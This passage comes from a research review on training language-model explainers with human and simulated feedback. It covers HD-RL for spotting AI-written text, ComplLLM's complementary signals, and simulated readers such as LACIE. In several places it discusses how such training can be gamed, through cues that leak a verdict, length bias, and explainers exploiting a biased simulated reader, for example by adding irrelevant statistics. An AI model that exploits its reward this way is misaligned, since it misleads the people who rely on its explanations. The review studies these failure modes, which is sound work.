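Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained explainer has moved from the original Qwen model. For each list that the explainer writes, the probability that the trained explainer would write it is divided by the probability that the original model would. Drift is the average of the logarithms of these ratios. If the trained explainer is ten times as likely as the original model to write a list, the logarithm is ln 10 = 2.30 and the penalty is 0.04 × 2.30 = 0.09, about as much as the explainer gains by raising q from 0.50 to 0.55.

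This penalty is needed because the response model is reliable only for explanations like those it learned from. Liu and colleagues point out that this concern does not arise when a fixed rule can check the output, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. No such rule can check how people will react to an explanation.

The penalty is an imperfect safeguard in HD-RL because it keeps the explainer close to Qwen's original writing, while the response model learned from cues written by three other models. The shared format probably makes Qwen's cues similar enough to theirs. *DeepSeekMath* describes another approach: keep retraining the reward model on new outputs while mixing in 10% of the old data. For HD-RL, that would mean asking volunteers to make decisions with the new cues. Shu and colleagues instead kept the response model fixed throughout training.

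Length is the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each extra 100 tokens lowers the reward by 0.1, so a longer cue has to improve the predicted decisions enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty may also counteract a bias that Liu and colleagues found in GRPO. The standard algorithm divides the effect of each output by its length, so a long bad output gets a weaker correction per token than a short one, and bad outputs can grow longer during training.

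### The trial with new readers

Shu and colleagues tested HD-RL against three other ways of training the same model. One replaced the volunteers' decisions with decisions by Qwen playing the reader. Another rewarded the explainer for correctly judging who wrote the text after listing its cues. The third had Qwen choose the better of two explanations and trained the explainer to produce the kind Qwen chose.

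They randomly assigned 693 people to one of the four explainers and collected 7,455 decisions on 678 texts that none of the explainers had trained on. The estimates in the table come from a regression that adjusts for differences in people's ability and in the texts' difficulty.

| Source of the training signal | People | Accuracy | On human texts | On AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decisions (HD-RL) | 230 | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
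| Simulated decisions | 136 | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| The model's own accuracy | 119 | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| AI preferences | 208 | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

HD-RL's advantage over each alternative was statistically significant (p = 0.001 or less). The 95% interval for HD-RL is 60.4% to 66.8%, compared with 50.9% to 59.2% for simulated decisions.

Readers of HD-RL's explanations answered "AI" for about 61% of AI texts and 33% of human texts, so HD-RL didn't get this result just by making people answer "AI" more often. Readers of the explainer trained on AI preferences answered "AI" for 44% of AI texts and 42% of human texts, so they could barely tell the two apart.

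The comparison with simulated decisions is the most informative because only the source of the decisions differed. Qwen was right 76.4% of the time when it played the reader, while the volunteers were right 51.3% of the time. A response model fitted to Qwen's decisions therefore learned what helps a much better judge of AI writing, and cues that are enough for Qwen may not be enough for most people.

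However, one group has 230 people and another has 119, which would almost never happen by chance if everyone were equally likely to be assigned to each group. Unequal assignment odds would be harmless if they stayed the same throughout the trial. But if people were more likely to leave some groups before making a decision, those who remained might not be comparable. People in every group made about 10 to 12 decisions on average, which is mildly reassuring.

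### Missing comparisons

The trial had no group that judged the texts without cues, so it can't measure what Guo and colleagues call the behavioural value of an explanation. The earlier experiments suggest that unaided people would score between 50% and 55%. If so, HD-RL's cues improved accuracy by roughly 10 points and the other explainers' cues did little. But those experiments used different texts and readers, and volunteers who seek out a media-forensics website may be better than average at the task.

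The other three explainers might also have made readers less accurate. With each of them, readers scored below 50% on AI texts, perhaps because the explainers' cues made AI writing seem human. If the explainers did lower accuracy, part of HD-RL's advantage would come from avoiding this harm, and its benefit over no explanation would be smaller than it appears from the table.

Feedback could also improve people's accuracy without any cues. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), a study of 254 Czech speakers, those who learned the right answer after each decision improved significantly. The volunteers who supplied HD-RL's training data got this kind of feedback. In the final trial, people's accuracy rose by about two percentage points over ten texts. A group with no cues would show how much people can learn from practice alone.

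The trial also didn't include an explainer trained on human preferences. Shu and colleagues used AI preferences as a cheaper substitute, citing research in which the two worked about equally well. But Qwen was a strongly biased judge. Even for AI texts, 83.6% of the explanations it preferred focused on features associated with human writing. People might share this bias or have a different one, so the 51.0% result doesn't show how well an explainer trained on human ratings would do.

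Also, no group saw cues from the untrained Qwen model. The volunteers' 51.3% accuracy gives a rough idea of how accurately people judge texts with cues from untrained models, but those cues came from other models, and the people and texts were different too.

### How the cues changed

The published examples suggest that HD-RL mainly changed how the explainer described AI-written texts. In one such text, a student asks for help building a computer processor in Quartus, a design program, and mentions that a scholarship depends on their grades. All four explainers cited the scholarship. The one trained on AI preferences listed it among "self-deprecating or specific contextual details" and included "emotional authenticity" as another cue. The HD-RL explainer described it as one of the "emotionally calibrated appeals" and included "carefully balanced disclaimers" and "smooth, progressively structured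 sentences" as other cues.

The evidence is the same in both lists, but the HD-RL cues make it sound calculated and the others make it sound sincere. For human texts, the four explainers wrote more similar cues, mostly about personal details, informal phrases and small mistakes. This fits the trial results, in which HD-RL led the next-best explainer by 12.5 points on AI texts but only 4.8 points on human texts.

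These are only a few examples, and not every cue suggested one answer so clearly. For another AI text, the HD-RL explainer pointed to "conversational hedging", which could easily suggest a human author. Still, the examples show that a list of cues can suggest a verdict without stating it. Shu and colleagues acknowledge this with their own example. Readers can take the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too" as a sign of AI if the cue describes it as a "neatly balanced" contrast, or as a sign of a person if the cue describes it as informal and emotive.

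This weakens the case for the format, because the cues are supposed to send readers back to the text to check for a feature. A reader can easily confirm that a post contains em dashes or the word "honestly", but not that an appeal is emotionally calibrated. Some readers may instead infer from the adjective what the AI thinks and answer accordingly.

### Are the cues a recommendation in disguise?

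Research on explanations of a model's answers has a similar problem, called label leakage, where the explanation gives the answer away. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) tests for it by checking whether a second model can guess the answer from the explanation alone. It then measures how much explanations help in two groups, those that leak the answer and those that don't, and averages the two results. By this test, explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another, and the paper argues that leakage doesn't make an explanation bad.

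Leakage makes a score harder to interpret. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) tested explanations that only named the predicted class. When the researchers replaced the class names with anonymous labels, these explanations outscored every real explanation method they tested. HD-RL's reward has the same weakness, because it depends on whether the reader's decision is correct, not on whether the reader learned anything from the text.

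An easy way to test HD-RL for leakage would be to show some people only the cues, with quotations removed, and ask them who wrote the missing text. If they did about as well as people who also saw the text, the cues would mostly be working as a disguised recommendation. Shu and colleagues report no such test.

The results are compatible with this possibility. The explainer that was trained on its own accuracy correctly judged 85.7% of texts by itself. Suppose that the HD-RL cues hint at a verdict that is right equally often, and that readers follow the hint in a share f of cases without looking at the text. As in the scan example, rejecting a wrong hint produces a correct decision:

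accuracy = 0.857f + 0.143(1 − f)

This equals 63.7% when f is about 0.69, so readers who followed a hidden verdict about 69% of the time, and otherwise did the opposite, would match the trial's result without using the text. Readers' accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the cues helped them notice real features of AI writing, though they may well have.

The 85.7% also means HD-RL did not achieve complementarity. The best human-AI team was 22 points less accurate than a model of the same size working alone. Readers who saw that model's verdict and accepted it 70% of the time would do as well as the HD-RL readers, and those who accepted it more often would do better. A group that saw the verdict and the model's confidence, without any cues, would therefore be a much harder baseline for HD-RL to beat than the three explainers in the trial.

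## Can an explainer be rewarded for the information it adds?

HD-RL needed 21,263 decisions from volunteers before training could start, and a new task would require collecting a new set. An easier alternative is to leave people out of the training and reward an explanation for how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from it. Estimating that gain requires only records of past cases and their outcomes. Shu and colleagues call one method of this kind, ComplLLM, a direct precedent for their own. Its weakness is that the people who read the explanations aren't ideal decision-makers.

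### Rewarding only what is new

Suppose an image model estimates from a chest X-ray whether a patient has heart disease, and a doctor also has the radiologist's written report. The report may mention a dozen findings, and the doctor mainly needs the ones that the model's estimate doesn't already reflect. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, call these complementary signals. They define the complementary value of a set of signals as

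complementary value = R(recommendation, signals) − R(recommendation)

As before, R is an ideal reasoner's average score.

In this invented example, 42 of the 100 patients have heart disease. The image model rates 40 patients as high risk and 60 as low risk. Each cell shows how many patients in that group have the disease.

| | Rated high risk | Rated low risk |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 30 of 40 | 12 of 60 |
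| Enlarged heart | 24 of 32 | 2 of 10 |
| No enlarged heart | 6 of 8 | 10 of 50 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 3 of 4 | 5 of 6 |
| No fluid | 27 of 36 | 7 of 54 |

With the recommendation alone, the ideal reasoner diagnoses heart disease in all the high-risk patients and none of the low-risk ones. These diagnoses are correct for 30 + 48 = 78 patients.

Without the recommendation, an enlarged heart is the more useful finding. Calling everyone healthy would be right for 58 patients. Knowing who has an enlarged heart raises this to 68, while knowing who has fluid raises it only to 64. But among patients with the same risk rating, the disease is equally common with and without an enlarged heart (75% in the high-risk group and 20% in the low-risk group). Once the reasoner has the rating, knowing about an enlarged heart never changes the best decision, so its complementary value is zero. Knowing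 about fluid changes some decisions, because five of the six low-risk patients who have it are ill. Diagnosing heart disease in those six raises the number of correct diagnoses from 78 to 82, so fluid has a complementary value of 4.

A system that listed the strongest predictors would put the enlarged heart first, whereas a reward for complementary value would give it no credit.

### Highlighting what people miss

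The recommendation in this formula can also be a person's own unaided decision, in which case the formula gives the human-complementary value discussed earlier. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, tested whether this value predicts how much an AI will help people.

In their experiment, 421 people guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six facts about each house, then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's estimate. The researchers relabeled two of the facts "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled them so that people couldn't interpret them. One AI used all six facts and the other used only the other four. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that both AIs were off by about 14% on average. But the first AI's estimates had more than twice the complementary value. Ideal use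 of them would have reduced people's error by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the second AI's.

One group saw only the AI's estimate. A second group also saw how much each fact had raised or lowered the estimate, according to a standard method called SHAP. A third group saw the SHAP amounts with highlights on the facts that supplied the most complementary information. The researchers chose the highlights using guesses collected earlier from other people, so this version of the method needs some human decisions.

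With the first AI, people who saw highlights reduced their error by 6.9 points, compared with 5.9 for those who saw SHAP alone and 6.0 for those who saw no explanation. With the second AI, people who saw highlights reduced their error by only 5.3 points, while the average across all three displays was 6.0. If the groups were about the same size, people using the second AI without highlights must have reduced their error by an average of about 6.3 points. So the first AI, which had more to add, helped people more than the second only when highlights showed them where to look. Highlights may even have made people's results worse with the second AI, which had little to add.

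These differences are small, and the researchers built the missing information into the task on purpose. They present the experiment as a proof of concept.

### How ComplLLM works

ComplLLM trains a language model to find complementary signals in text. The training data are past cases, each with a text, a recommendation and an outcome. In the X-ray task, the text is the radiologist's report, the recommendation is an image model's estimated probability of heart trouble, and the outcome comes from blood tests. The language model is Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Training has four steps:

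1. Qwen reads every text and lists the findings it mentions, each marked as present, absent or uncertain. The researchers drop findings that are too rare to study, such as those in fewer than about 20 reports. Qwen then goes through the texts again and judges whether each remaining finding occurs in each one. It makes every judgment seven times, and the majority answer counts.
2. A regression estimates how likely the outcome is for each combination of recommendation and findings. It starts with the recommendation alone and repeatedly adds the finding that most improves the prediction, then does the same for pairs of findings. It stops when the improvements become too small.
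3. For each case, the researchers use the regression to pick out findings that occur in the text and improve the best decision by more than a set margin. They fine-tune Qwen to produce this reference list. If nothing in the text would help, the correct list is empty.
4. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, the algorithm that HD-RL also uses, then improves the model further. Qwen writes 12 lists for each case and receives a reward for each.

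The reward depends on how the new list compares with the reference list:

| Qwen's list | Reward |
|---|---|
| Empty, and the reference list is also empty | 1 |
| Contains only findings that occur in the text | gain from Qwen's list ÷ gain from the reference list |
| Contains a finding that doesn't occur in the text | 0 |

If the reference list would raise the ideal reasoner's score on a case by 0.2 and Qwen's list would raise it by 0.1, the reward is 0.5. A list of true findings that the recommendation already reflects gets no reward because it doesn't raise the score. The last row discourages Qwen from inventing a finding that would be informative if it were real. This safeguard is only as reliable as Qwen's own reading in the first step, which determines which findings count as present.

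For each task, fine-tuning took an hour and a half and reinforcement learning took 30 hours on four specialized chips. Collecting the volunteers' decisions for HD-RL took four months.

The reward covers only the list of findings, but Qwen also learns to write reasoning before the list. To create the fine-tuning examples, the researchers gave Qwen the reference list and had it justify each finding by quoting the report and explaining why the finding adds information to the image model's estimate. They told Qwen to assume that the estimate already reflected any heart-related finding missing from the list. The justification may be right, but Qwen writes it to fit a list that the regression has already chosen, which makes it plausible in the sense used earlier but not necessarily faithful.

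### Tests on past cases

Guo and colleagues first tested ComplLLM on cases where they knew the right answer. They generated artificial outcomes from the findings in real radiology reports, and recommendations that left out two of those findings, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them. The right answer was therefore to report these two findings. ComplLLM's F1 score, which penalizes both missed findings and false reports, was 0.67 out of 1. Untrained Qwen scored 0.42, or 0.38 when the prompt included three examples.

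They then used three real tasks. In content moderation, the recommendation was one rater's judgment of whether a chatbot's reply was toxic, and the outcome was the majority judgment. The conversations came from *DICES Dataset* (2023), which has about 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations and about 120 for each of another 350. In paper reviewing, the recommendation was a language model's opinion on whether a conference would accept a paper, the text was the human reviews, and the outcome was the conference's decision.

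The table shows the accuracy of a regression that combined the recommendation with each method's statistically significant signals. One comparison method, HypotheSAE, looks for features of a text that predict the outcome but does not use the recommendation. The other, BERTopic, only groups texts by topic.

| Task | Recommendation alone | With ComplLLM | With HypotheSAE | With BERTopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
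| Chest X-rays | 81.9% | 83.9% | 83.1% | 81.8% |
| Content moderation | 84.7% | 87.8% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Paper reviewing | 62.7% | 69.2% | 64.9% | 62.7% |

ComplLLM did best on all three tasks, although its lead on the X-rays was under one point. In paper reviewing, the people who made the final decisions had read the same reviews, which makes the large gain there less surprising. Most of the benefit came from fine-tuning. Without reinforcement learning, results on the real tasks were only slightly lower, but they varied more.

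The researchers also gave the paper-reviewing signals to another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and asked it to predict the decisions. It was right 79.7% of the time with the paper, the human reviews and the signals, and 78.8% without the signals. The interval printed for the second figure, 75.9% to 77.6%, doesn't include 78.8%, so at least one of those numbers is wrong. Either way, the benefit was small, perhaps because a model that can read the full reviews already finds most of what the signals contain.

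### What two physicians thought

A cardiologist and an internist each looked at ComplLLM's signals for a few X-ray cases. They thought most of the signals matched their medical knowledge. Both could imagine using such a tool to make the lists of supporting and contradictory evidence that clinicians already write. The cardiologist thought it could also help emergency doctors and general internists, who have less training in cardiology.

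The doctors' criticisms are more informative. The cardiologist noticed that ComplLLM had missed a patient's history of heart problems. The internist thought that the signals in one case might agree with the image model's estimate instead of adding to it. Both objected to a signal that combined two findings, no fluid around the lungs and no collapsed lung, because a collapsed lung has little to do with heart disease.

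Yet in the regression, the absence of a collapsed lung was the most valuable X-ray signal, worth 0.48 percentage points of accuracy. Radiologists may be more likely to mention it for some kinds of patients than for others, in which case the signal would reflect reporting habits rather than anything about the heart. A reward based on outcome records would be the same in either case. Such a signal could improve a regression's predictions without giving a doctor any reason to change a diagnosis, and it could stop working at a hospital with different reporting habits.

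Guo and colleagues acknowledge that dropping rare findings could remove important ones. To check, they added the dropped findings back, and accuracy on the X-ray task changed by 0.1 points (95% interval −0.4 to 0.6). This is weak reassurance, because average accuracy hardly responds to rare findings. A finding that appears in 19 of 6,000 reports and corrects the decision every time would matter a great deal to those 19 patients but add only 0.3 points.

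The paper also discusses a limitation that arises when someone decides alone and then uses ComplLLM to look for what they missed. That person may learn from the signals and start to notice the same findings unaided. The signals would then be worth less than estimated from the old records, and the model would need retraining.

### Do the signals help people?

Guo and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment on content moderation to test whether people decide better with the signals. Each of 232 people read 28 conversations, judged whether the chatbot's last reply in each was toxic, and earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer. They judged seven conversations in each of four conditions, in varying order. In every condition they also saw an existing rating, the kind used as the recommendation during training.

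| Additional help | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Signals from HypotheSAE | 48.0% |
| Signals from ComplLLM | 60.9% |
| A "toxic" or "not toxic" label from an AI | 48.2% |

ComplLLM's signals clearly beat all three alternatives, which didn't differ meaningfully from one another. The label came from another copy of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had trained to predict the majority judgment directly.

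The benefit varied a lot between people. In the statistical model, it averaged 0.45 log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.46. If individual benefits follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, about one person in six would do no better with the signals, or would do worse.

The scores are low in all four conditions. The existing ratings matched the majority 84.7% of the time in the test data, so people could have scored about 85% by copying them. They could have scored at least 50% by always giving the more common answer. Guo and colleagues, in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, warn that when people do worse than someone who knows only how common each answer is, telling them those frequencies could also improve their performance. ComplLLM's signals are therefore better than no help, but the experiment doesn't show that they are the best help available. The team also fell far short of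 complementarity.

The gain is also oddly large. An ideal reader would gain 3.1 points from adding the signals to the existing rating, but these people gained 11.1 points. They used the rating poorly, so much of their gain may have come from information it already contained. ComplLLM does not reward repeating such information, although doing so can help a reader who has ignored the recommendation.

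We also can't be sure that the training caused the improvement. ComplLLM's signals came with a short excerpt from the conversation and a sentence explaining the pattern, such as promoting violence or offering a safe alternative. The description of the HypotheSAE condition mentions only the features. Quoting the relevant passage could help whatever reward the model had learned from. A group that saw excerpts and explanations from Qwen without this training would have tested this.

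### Why didn't the label help?

The label was probably the easiest way to a high score. ComplLLM's signals combined with the existing rating reached 87.8% accuracy on this task, and the model that produced the label was about as accurate. People didn't have to interpret anything to benefit from the label, yet they did no better with it than with no help.

One likely reason is that people trusted their own judgment more. *AI Design Sufficient Statistics* (2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to AI predictions. Overconfidence in their own judgment explained more of this than a lack of confidence in the AI. Someone who disagrees with a bare label has no reason to reconsider, but an excerpt and a named pattern at least give them something to check.

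The task may also have mattered. The correct answer was whatever most raters had said, so someone with a different idea of toxicity would keep getting it wrong. People who saw that a reply "offers safe alternative" may have learned something about the raters' standard that a label doesn't reveal. If so, the result may not carry over to tasks like diagnosis, where the correct answer doesn't depend on other people's opinions.

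### Available and usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, distinguish the information in a message from the information that a particular observer can use. An encrypted message contains the enemy's plans, and someone with unlimited computing power could read them, but to everyone else it is useless. Usable information is defined for an observer who is limited to a certain set of prediction methods, V:

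usable information = lowest error without the message − lowest error with the message

Error here is the negative average logarithmic score, and the observer may use only the methods in V. Decrypting a message adds nothing for an observer with unlimited computing power but a great deal for a limited one. ComplLLM's signals may help in a similar way, by extracting a few useful facts from a long text that people would read less carefully than the model does.

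This theory doesn't explain why the label failed, because anyone can use a label by copying it. The definition assumes that the observer uses the best method available to them, but real people often don't. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people tried to spot deepfake videos. They found that the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available in the task, while people's own decisions contained about 15%. The decisions people made with the AI's help contained only about 30%, less than half as much as the AI's predictions.

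Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe this loss with a simple equation:

benefit of AI advice = value of its new information − penalty for using it badly

Amin and colleagues focus on counting the same evidence twice, the opposite mistake to ignoring advice. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray is three times as common in patients who have it. A doctor who sees the shadow should put the chance of disease at 75%. An AI that has seen only the same shadow also reports 75%. If the doctor treats the report as separate evidence, the odds become 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90%, although the report adds no new evidence. If treatment makes sense only above 80%, the doctor will wrongly decide to treat. In their model, when most of the AI's information overlaps with the person's, it is always better to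 let one of them decide alone.

Rewarding complementary value should make people less likely to double-count the evidence behind the recommendation. But a doctor who has already read the radiologist's report could still count a finding twice when ComplLLM also lists it.

Readers can also misunderstand what a list leaves out. In the invented example, ComplLLM wouldn't mention an enlarged heart because the image model's rating already reflects it. A doctor who doesn't know how ComplLLM chooses signals might assume that the heart is normal. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, point out that ComplLLM's framework assumes a reader who makes the best use of the signals. For a related problem, in which an algorithm chooses a few facts about a case to show a person, they prove that the best choice for readers who understand the selection can be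 arbitrarily bad for readers who take the facts at face value.

Guo and Spiess recommend designing for readers who take the facts at face value. The best facts for these readers are much easier to compute, and readers who understand how the facts were chosen can still benefit from them. In a simulation based on about 1,500 homes in Minneapolis–St. Paul, picking up to ten facts separately for each home cut the error by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. The simulated readers followed fixed rules for updating their beliefs, so the result doesn't show how real people would respond. ComplLLM could similarly score each list by what a reader who takes it at face value would decide, instead of by what an ideal reasoner could achieve.

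## Can simulated readers replace people in training?

A language model can also take the reader's place during training. It reads an explanation and makes a decision, and the explainer earns a reward if the decision is good. Unlike a human response model, this simulated reader doesn't require data on people's decisions in the task.

Developers want simulated readers because reinforcement learning uses far more judgments than people can supply. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model in 1,500 steps of 512 paragraphs each, for a total of 768,000 readings. When they later tested the model with people, they paid 85 cents per task and allowed three minutes. At those rates, using human readers for the training would have taken 38,400 hours and cost about $650,000.

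### Text that supports good forecasts

Language models often state false claims with complete confidence, so readers can't tell which claims to doubt. Band and colleagues wanted a model whose text lets people make calibrated forecasts, meaning that the answers they give a 40% chance turn out to be right 40% of the time. The training had four steps:

1. Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, wrote eight paragraphs on the topic of a trivia question. Another model, Claude 2, merged them into one paragraph that gave each claim a confidence based on how many of the eight contained it. The researchers fine-tuned Llama to write such paragraphs itself.
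2. Claude played the reader. It read a paragraph and a related question, listed the possible answers and gave each a probability. Its instructions were to use only the paragraph and ignore what it already knew.
3. Two smaller models learned to imitate Claude's forecasts, because calling Claude for every paragraph would have been too slow. One listed the answers and the other assigned the probabilities.
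4. Reinforcement learning rewarded Llama for paragraphs that led this stand-in reader to give the correct answer a high probability.

Apart from a penalty for drift like the one in HD-RL, the reward was

reward = ln(probability of the correct answer) − 5 × |1 − sum of all the probabilities|

The first term is the logarithmic score. The second is a penalty, needed because the stand-in reader judges each answer separately, so its probabilities may not add up to 100%. Without it, a paragraph that led the reader to give 100% to both Paris and Lyon would earn a perfect score whenever either was right. The penalty deducts 5 points from that paragraph's score.

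The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between the confidence of a group of forecasts and their accuracy. A perfect score is 0.

| Training | Claude as reader | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for correct answers | 0.367 | 0.404 |
| Fine-tuned to state its confidence | 0.166 | 0.163 |
| The same, then rewarded through the stand-in reader | 0.108 | 0.116 |

The first row is a weak baseline because that model didn't learn to express doubt. The automated test therefore set the reader's confidence at 100% on every question, and the calibration error equaled the share of wrong answers. The improvement from the second row to the third is what the stand-in reader contributed. Among human readers, the error fell from 0.163 to 0.116, though the 95% intervals overlap slightly (0.135 to 0.192 and 0.091 to 0.145). Accuracy with human readers was between 57% and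 60% for all three models.

The human test also didn't measure what people came to believe. Readers could see the correct answer. They had to take the text literally and report how much confidence the paragraph gave its top answer and whether that answer was right. The researchers chose 15 readers from 117 applicants and later dropped five who disagreed with Claude too often. The close match between the two columns therefore shows that careful people can extract percentages from a paragraph much as Claude does, but not that ordinary readers would believe those percentages or make better decisions. HD-RL later used a similar reward, but its stand-in reader learned from people's decisions instead of another model's.

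### Rationales that help with related questions

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) first tested a language model's rationales (short written explanations) on people. They had each person answer a question, read a rationale, and answer the question again. They labelled the rationale useful if it corrected a wrong answer, not useful if the second answer was wrong, and unsure if both answers were right, since the reader may not have needed it.

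On a set of yes-or-no questions, 17.8% of rationales were classed as useful, 35.0% as not useful and 47.2% as unsure. On a set of multiple-choice questions, 15.3% were useful. These percentages are low partly because a rationale can't correct an answer that is already right. On the yes-or-no questions, at least a third of the wrong first answers became right (17.8 out of at most 52.8).

The researchers also noticed that useful rationales helped people answer related questions, such as a rephrased version of the original or one that needs similar reasoning. They couldn't ask people all these questions during training, so they used language models instead. Their score, GEN-U, compares the answers to each related question from two small models, only one of which is given the rationale.

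| Answer without the rationale | Answer with the rationale | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Right or wrong | Wrong | −1 |

A rationale's GEN-U is its most common score across the related questions. GEN-U tracked usefulness to people only weakly, at 0.23 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The accuracy of the model that wrote the rationales tracked usefulness even more weakly, at 0.04.

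Joshi and colleagues then used GEN-U as a reward. Useful rationales rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and rationales that were not useful fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. They describe the second change as removing 4% of misleading rationales, but this category also includes rationales whose readers were wrong from the start. The test set had only about 460 questions, so the changes amount to roughly 9 and 18 questions, and chance may explain much of them. The model's own accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%.

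A later paper, *Policy-to-Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), rewards each sentence of an explanation by how much it raises a second language model's estimate of the probability that an AI agent made the decision it did. The raw estimates were noisy, so the researchers trained another model to clean them up, using cases where the second model had picked out the agent's decision. Without this step, performance fell by 4% to 16%. But the reward is based on the agent's decision even when that decision was wrong, so it favours explanations that make an AI predictable, which may not be the ones that help people decide well.

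### Answers that sound as sure as they should

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained a model, the speaker, on whether a simulated listener accepts its answers. The speaker wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The listener, another language model, estimated how likely it was to accept each one, and the researchers counted anything above a threshold as acceptance. They ranked the outcomes like this:

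1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one (equally good).
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

Training then made the speaker more likely to write the higher-ranked response in each pair. The ranking penalizes overreliance more than underreliance, which is more appropriate for medical advice than for trivia.

The listener was supposed to judge how confident a response sounded. It was told to ignore any prior knowledge about the question, but it often used that knowledge anyway, especially when the same model also wrote the responses. The researchers therefore replaced the answer in each response with a placeholder to make the listener rely more on the wording.

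The researchers then tested the speaker on people and left out the questions that people could already answer.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

People followed right advice about as often as before, but followed wrong advice 41% of the time instead of 76%. This is the same pattern as the discriminating explanation in the scan example. It is the most encouraging human result for a simulated reader, although it comes from only five people.

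Some of the improvement may have come from the speaker declining to answer. In the automated tests, it gave no answer to 25% of questions after training, compared with 1% before, and "I don't know" is easy to reject. The training also taught the speaker to sound certain when it was right. For example, when asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason and answered December with 100% confidence.

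### How closely do language models imitate people?

LACIE's listener decides whether to accept an answer based on how confident it sounds. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared models with people on a similar decision. In an earlier experiment, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up themselves. They relied on 83–90% of answers with strongly confident wording, 50–60% with moderately confident wording and 6–15% with weakly confident wording, depending on the subject of the question.

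The language models responded very differently from people and from one another. Phi 3.5 relied on 66–93% of the weakly worded answers, while Qwen 0.5B, the smallest model, relied on none. In a second version of the test, the model closest to people was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Qwen 72B was off by 30.9 points, but its results ranked the conditions in nearly the same order as people's did (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is identical).

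Getting the order right could be enough for training, since algorithms like GRPO compare explanations of the same case. But most of the order in this experiment comes from the obvious difference between confident and hesitant wording. A rule that gave every subject the same rate for each level of confidence would score 0.94. Training requires finer distinctions, such as which of eight explanations of one scan will help most.

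Wang and Hu tested fairly old open-weight models, but newer and stronger ones aren't reliably more realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers who asked an AI agent for help with flights or purchases, then had 31 language models play the same customers. The best model scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of how closely behaviour and ratings matched people's, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their information at once and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. They also rated the conversations more favourably than people did. An explainer trained with simulated readers like these would rarely have its advice disputed.

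The match also depends on whom the model imitates. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

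Simulated readers that match people's writing style may not fully reproduce their behavior. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes simulated players of the board game Othello who asked an AI for help. After the researchers added 14 examples of real players' messages to the prompt, the simulated messages matched the real ones almost perfectly in style (0.97 out of 1). But the conversations reproduced only some of the patterns found with real players, and not the one for thinking aloud.

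All these studies except Wang and Hu's are about conversations, and none measures how people decide after reading an explanation. The HD-RL trial is still the most direct evidence on that, and in it simulated decisions produced a less helpful explainer than human decisions did.

### How a simulated reader can mislead training

A simulated reader can have too much knowledge, as the one in the HD-RL trial did. For example, an explanation might point out a fracture that a junior doctor would miss. A simulated reader with a specialist's knowledge would make the right diagnosis without it, so the explanation would receive no more reward than an empty one.

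Simulated readers also vary too little. People differ in what they know and how carefully they read, whereas a language model with a fixed prompt tends to respond much the same way each time. An explainer can then learn wording that works for that reader and few others. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports this problem in training an agent that helps users with tasks. It compares two training runs that used the same model as the simulated user, one with very little randomness in the user's replies and one with much more. The agent trained with the more predictable user scored higher during training but got worse with a different simulated user. The other agent scored lower during training, but its performance with the different user held steady or improved and eventually overtook the first agent's.

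Training also magnifies any error in a simulated reader because it favours the explanations that score highest. Suppose eight explanations are equally good, but the reader's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of eight draws from a bell curve is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning explanation will typically look about 7 points better than it is. Random errors largely cancel out over many cases, but consistent ones don't. If a simulated reader always trusts text that contains statistics, the explainer will learn to include statistics whether or not they are relevant.

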